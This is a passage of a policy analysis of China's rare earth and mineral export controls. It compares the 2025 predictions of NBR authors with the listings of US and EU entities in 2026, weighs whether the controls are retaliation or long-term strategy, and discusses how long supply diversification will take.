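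In January 2025 the authors expected China to make only limited use of formal tools against individual companies, because it wanted to look open to foreign investors. They were discussing the Unreliable Entity List and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, not the export control list. Even so, China has targeted companies much more freely than they expected. It added 14 American organisations to the Unreliable Entity List on the day of the October package. In June 2026 it put ten more on the export control list, apparently in response to a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. A month later it imposed a similar ban on 14 organisations in the European Union after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies, according to the same outlet's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

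According to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), two of the ten American companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, had received more federal money for rare earths than any others, $550 million and $1.6 billion respectively. This fits one of the criteria in the 2025 report, whose authors had expected Beijing to target what the US government was paying to build up, though they had applied the idea only to minerals.

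### Retaliation or long-term strategy

The NBR authors see China's controls since 2023 as retaliation and as "lawfare", the use of law to put pressure on an opponent. The timing supports their view. The gallium ban came a day after new American chip controls, and the October 2025 package came ten days after the American ownership rule. Cui describes the same sequence but calls China's response reciprocal and blames the United States for the escalation. Koren and her colleagues at CSIS think that both governments now use export controls as leverage in negotiations.

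Other analysts pay more attention to what China had built before it retaliated. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) describe a system that China built over a decade, mainly for deterrence and coercion but also to help Chinese industry. Gong thinks its strength comes from market dominance, well-drafted law and official discretion. China refines about 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths. After losing a World Trade Organization case over its rare earth quotas in 2014, it learned to present its restrictions as security rules. The NBR authors had made much the same point about law, and dominance is one of their criteria. They had also noticed official discretion in the vague wording of the rules and in where the gallium went, but they did not include it in their scores.

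Sources disagree more about the benefits to Chinese industry. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's Mineral Export Restrictions* (2025) lists keeping minerals cheaper at home than abroad among the aims of the controls, and Chou sees the backlog of licences as part of a long-term technology strategy. But controls do not reliably make minerals cheap in China. Camba's *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) reports that one important Chinese rare earth price rose about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments, and that China's own magnet makers had to pay the higher price.

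Retaliation explains the timing of China's export controls better than it explains which ones China keeps. Washington cut most of its new tariffs in May 2025, but the licensing requirements China imposed on rare earths that April have remained in place for more than a year since. Beijing may want them as a permanent policy tool, or it may be waiting for a better offer before lifting them.

Either way, the controls may lose power as other countries find new suppliers. Camba expects this to happen fairly quickly, as it did in Japan after a rare earth dispute with China in 2010, and Gong also thinks the controls weaken the leverage they give China. The Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the change will be quick, since the United States had fifteen years of warning after that dispute and still had no adequate response when the controls came. Camba also expects many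 of the new mines and refineries to reach full capacity only in the early 2030s, and he thinks dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace than most.
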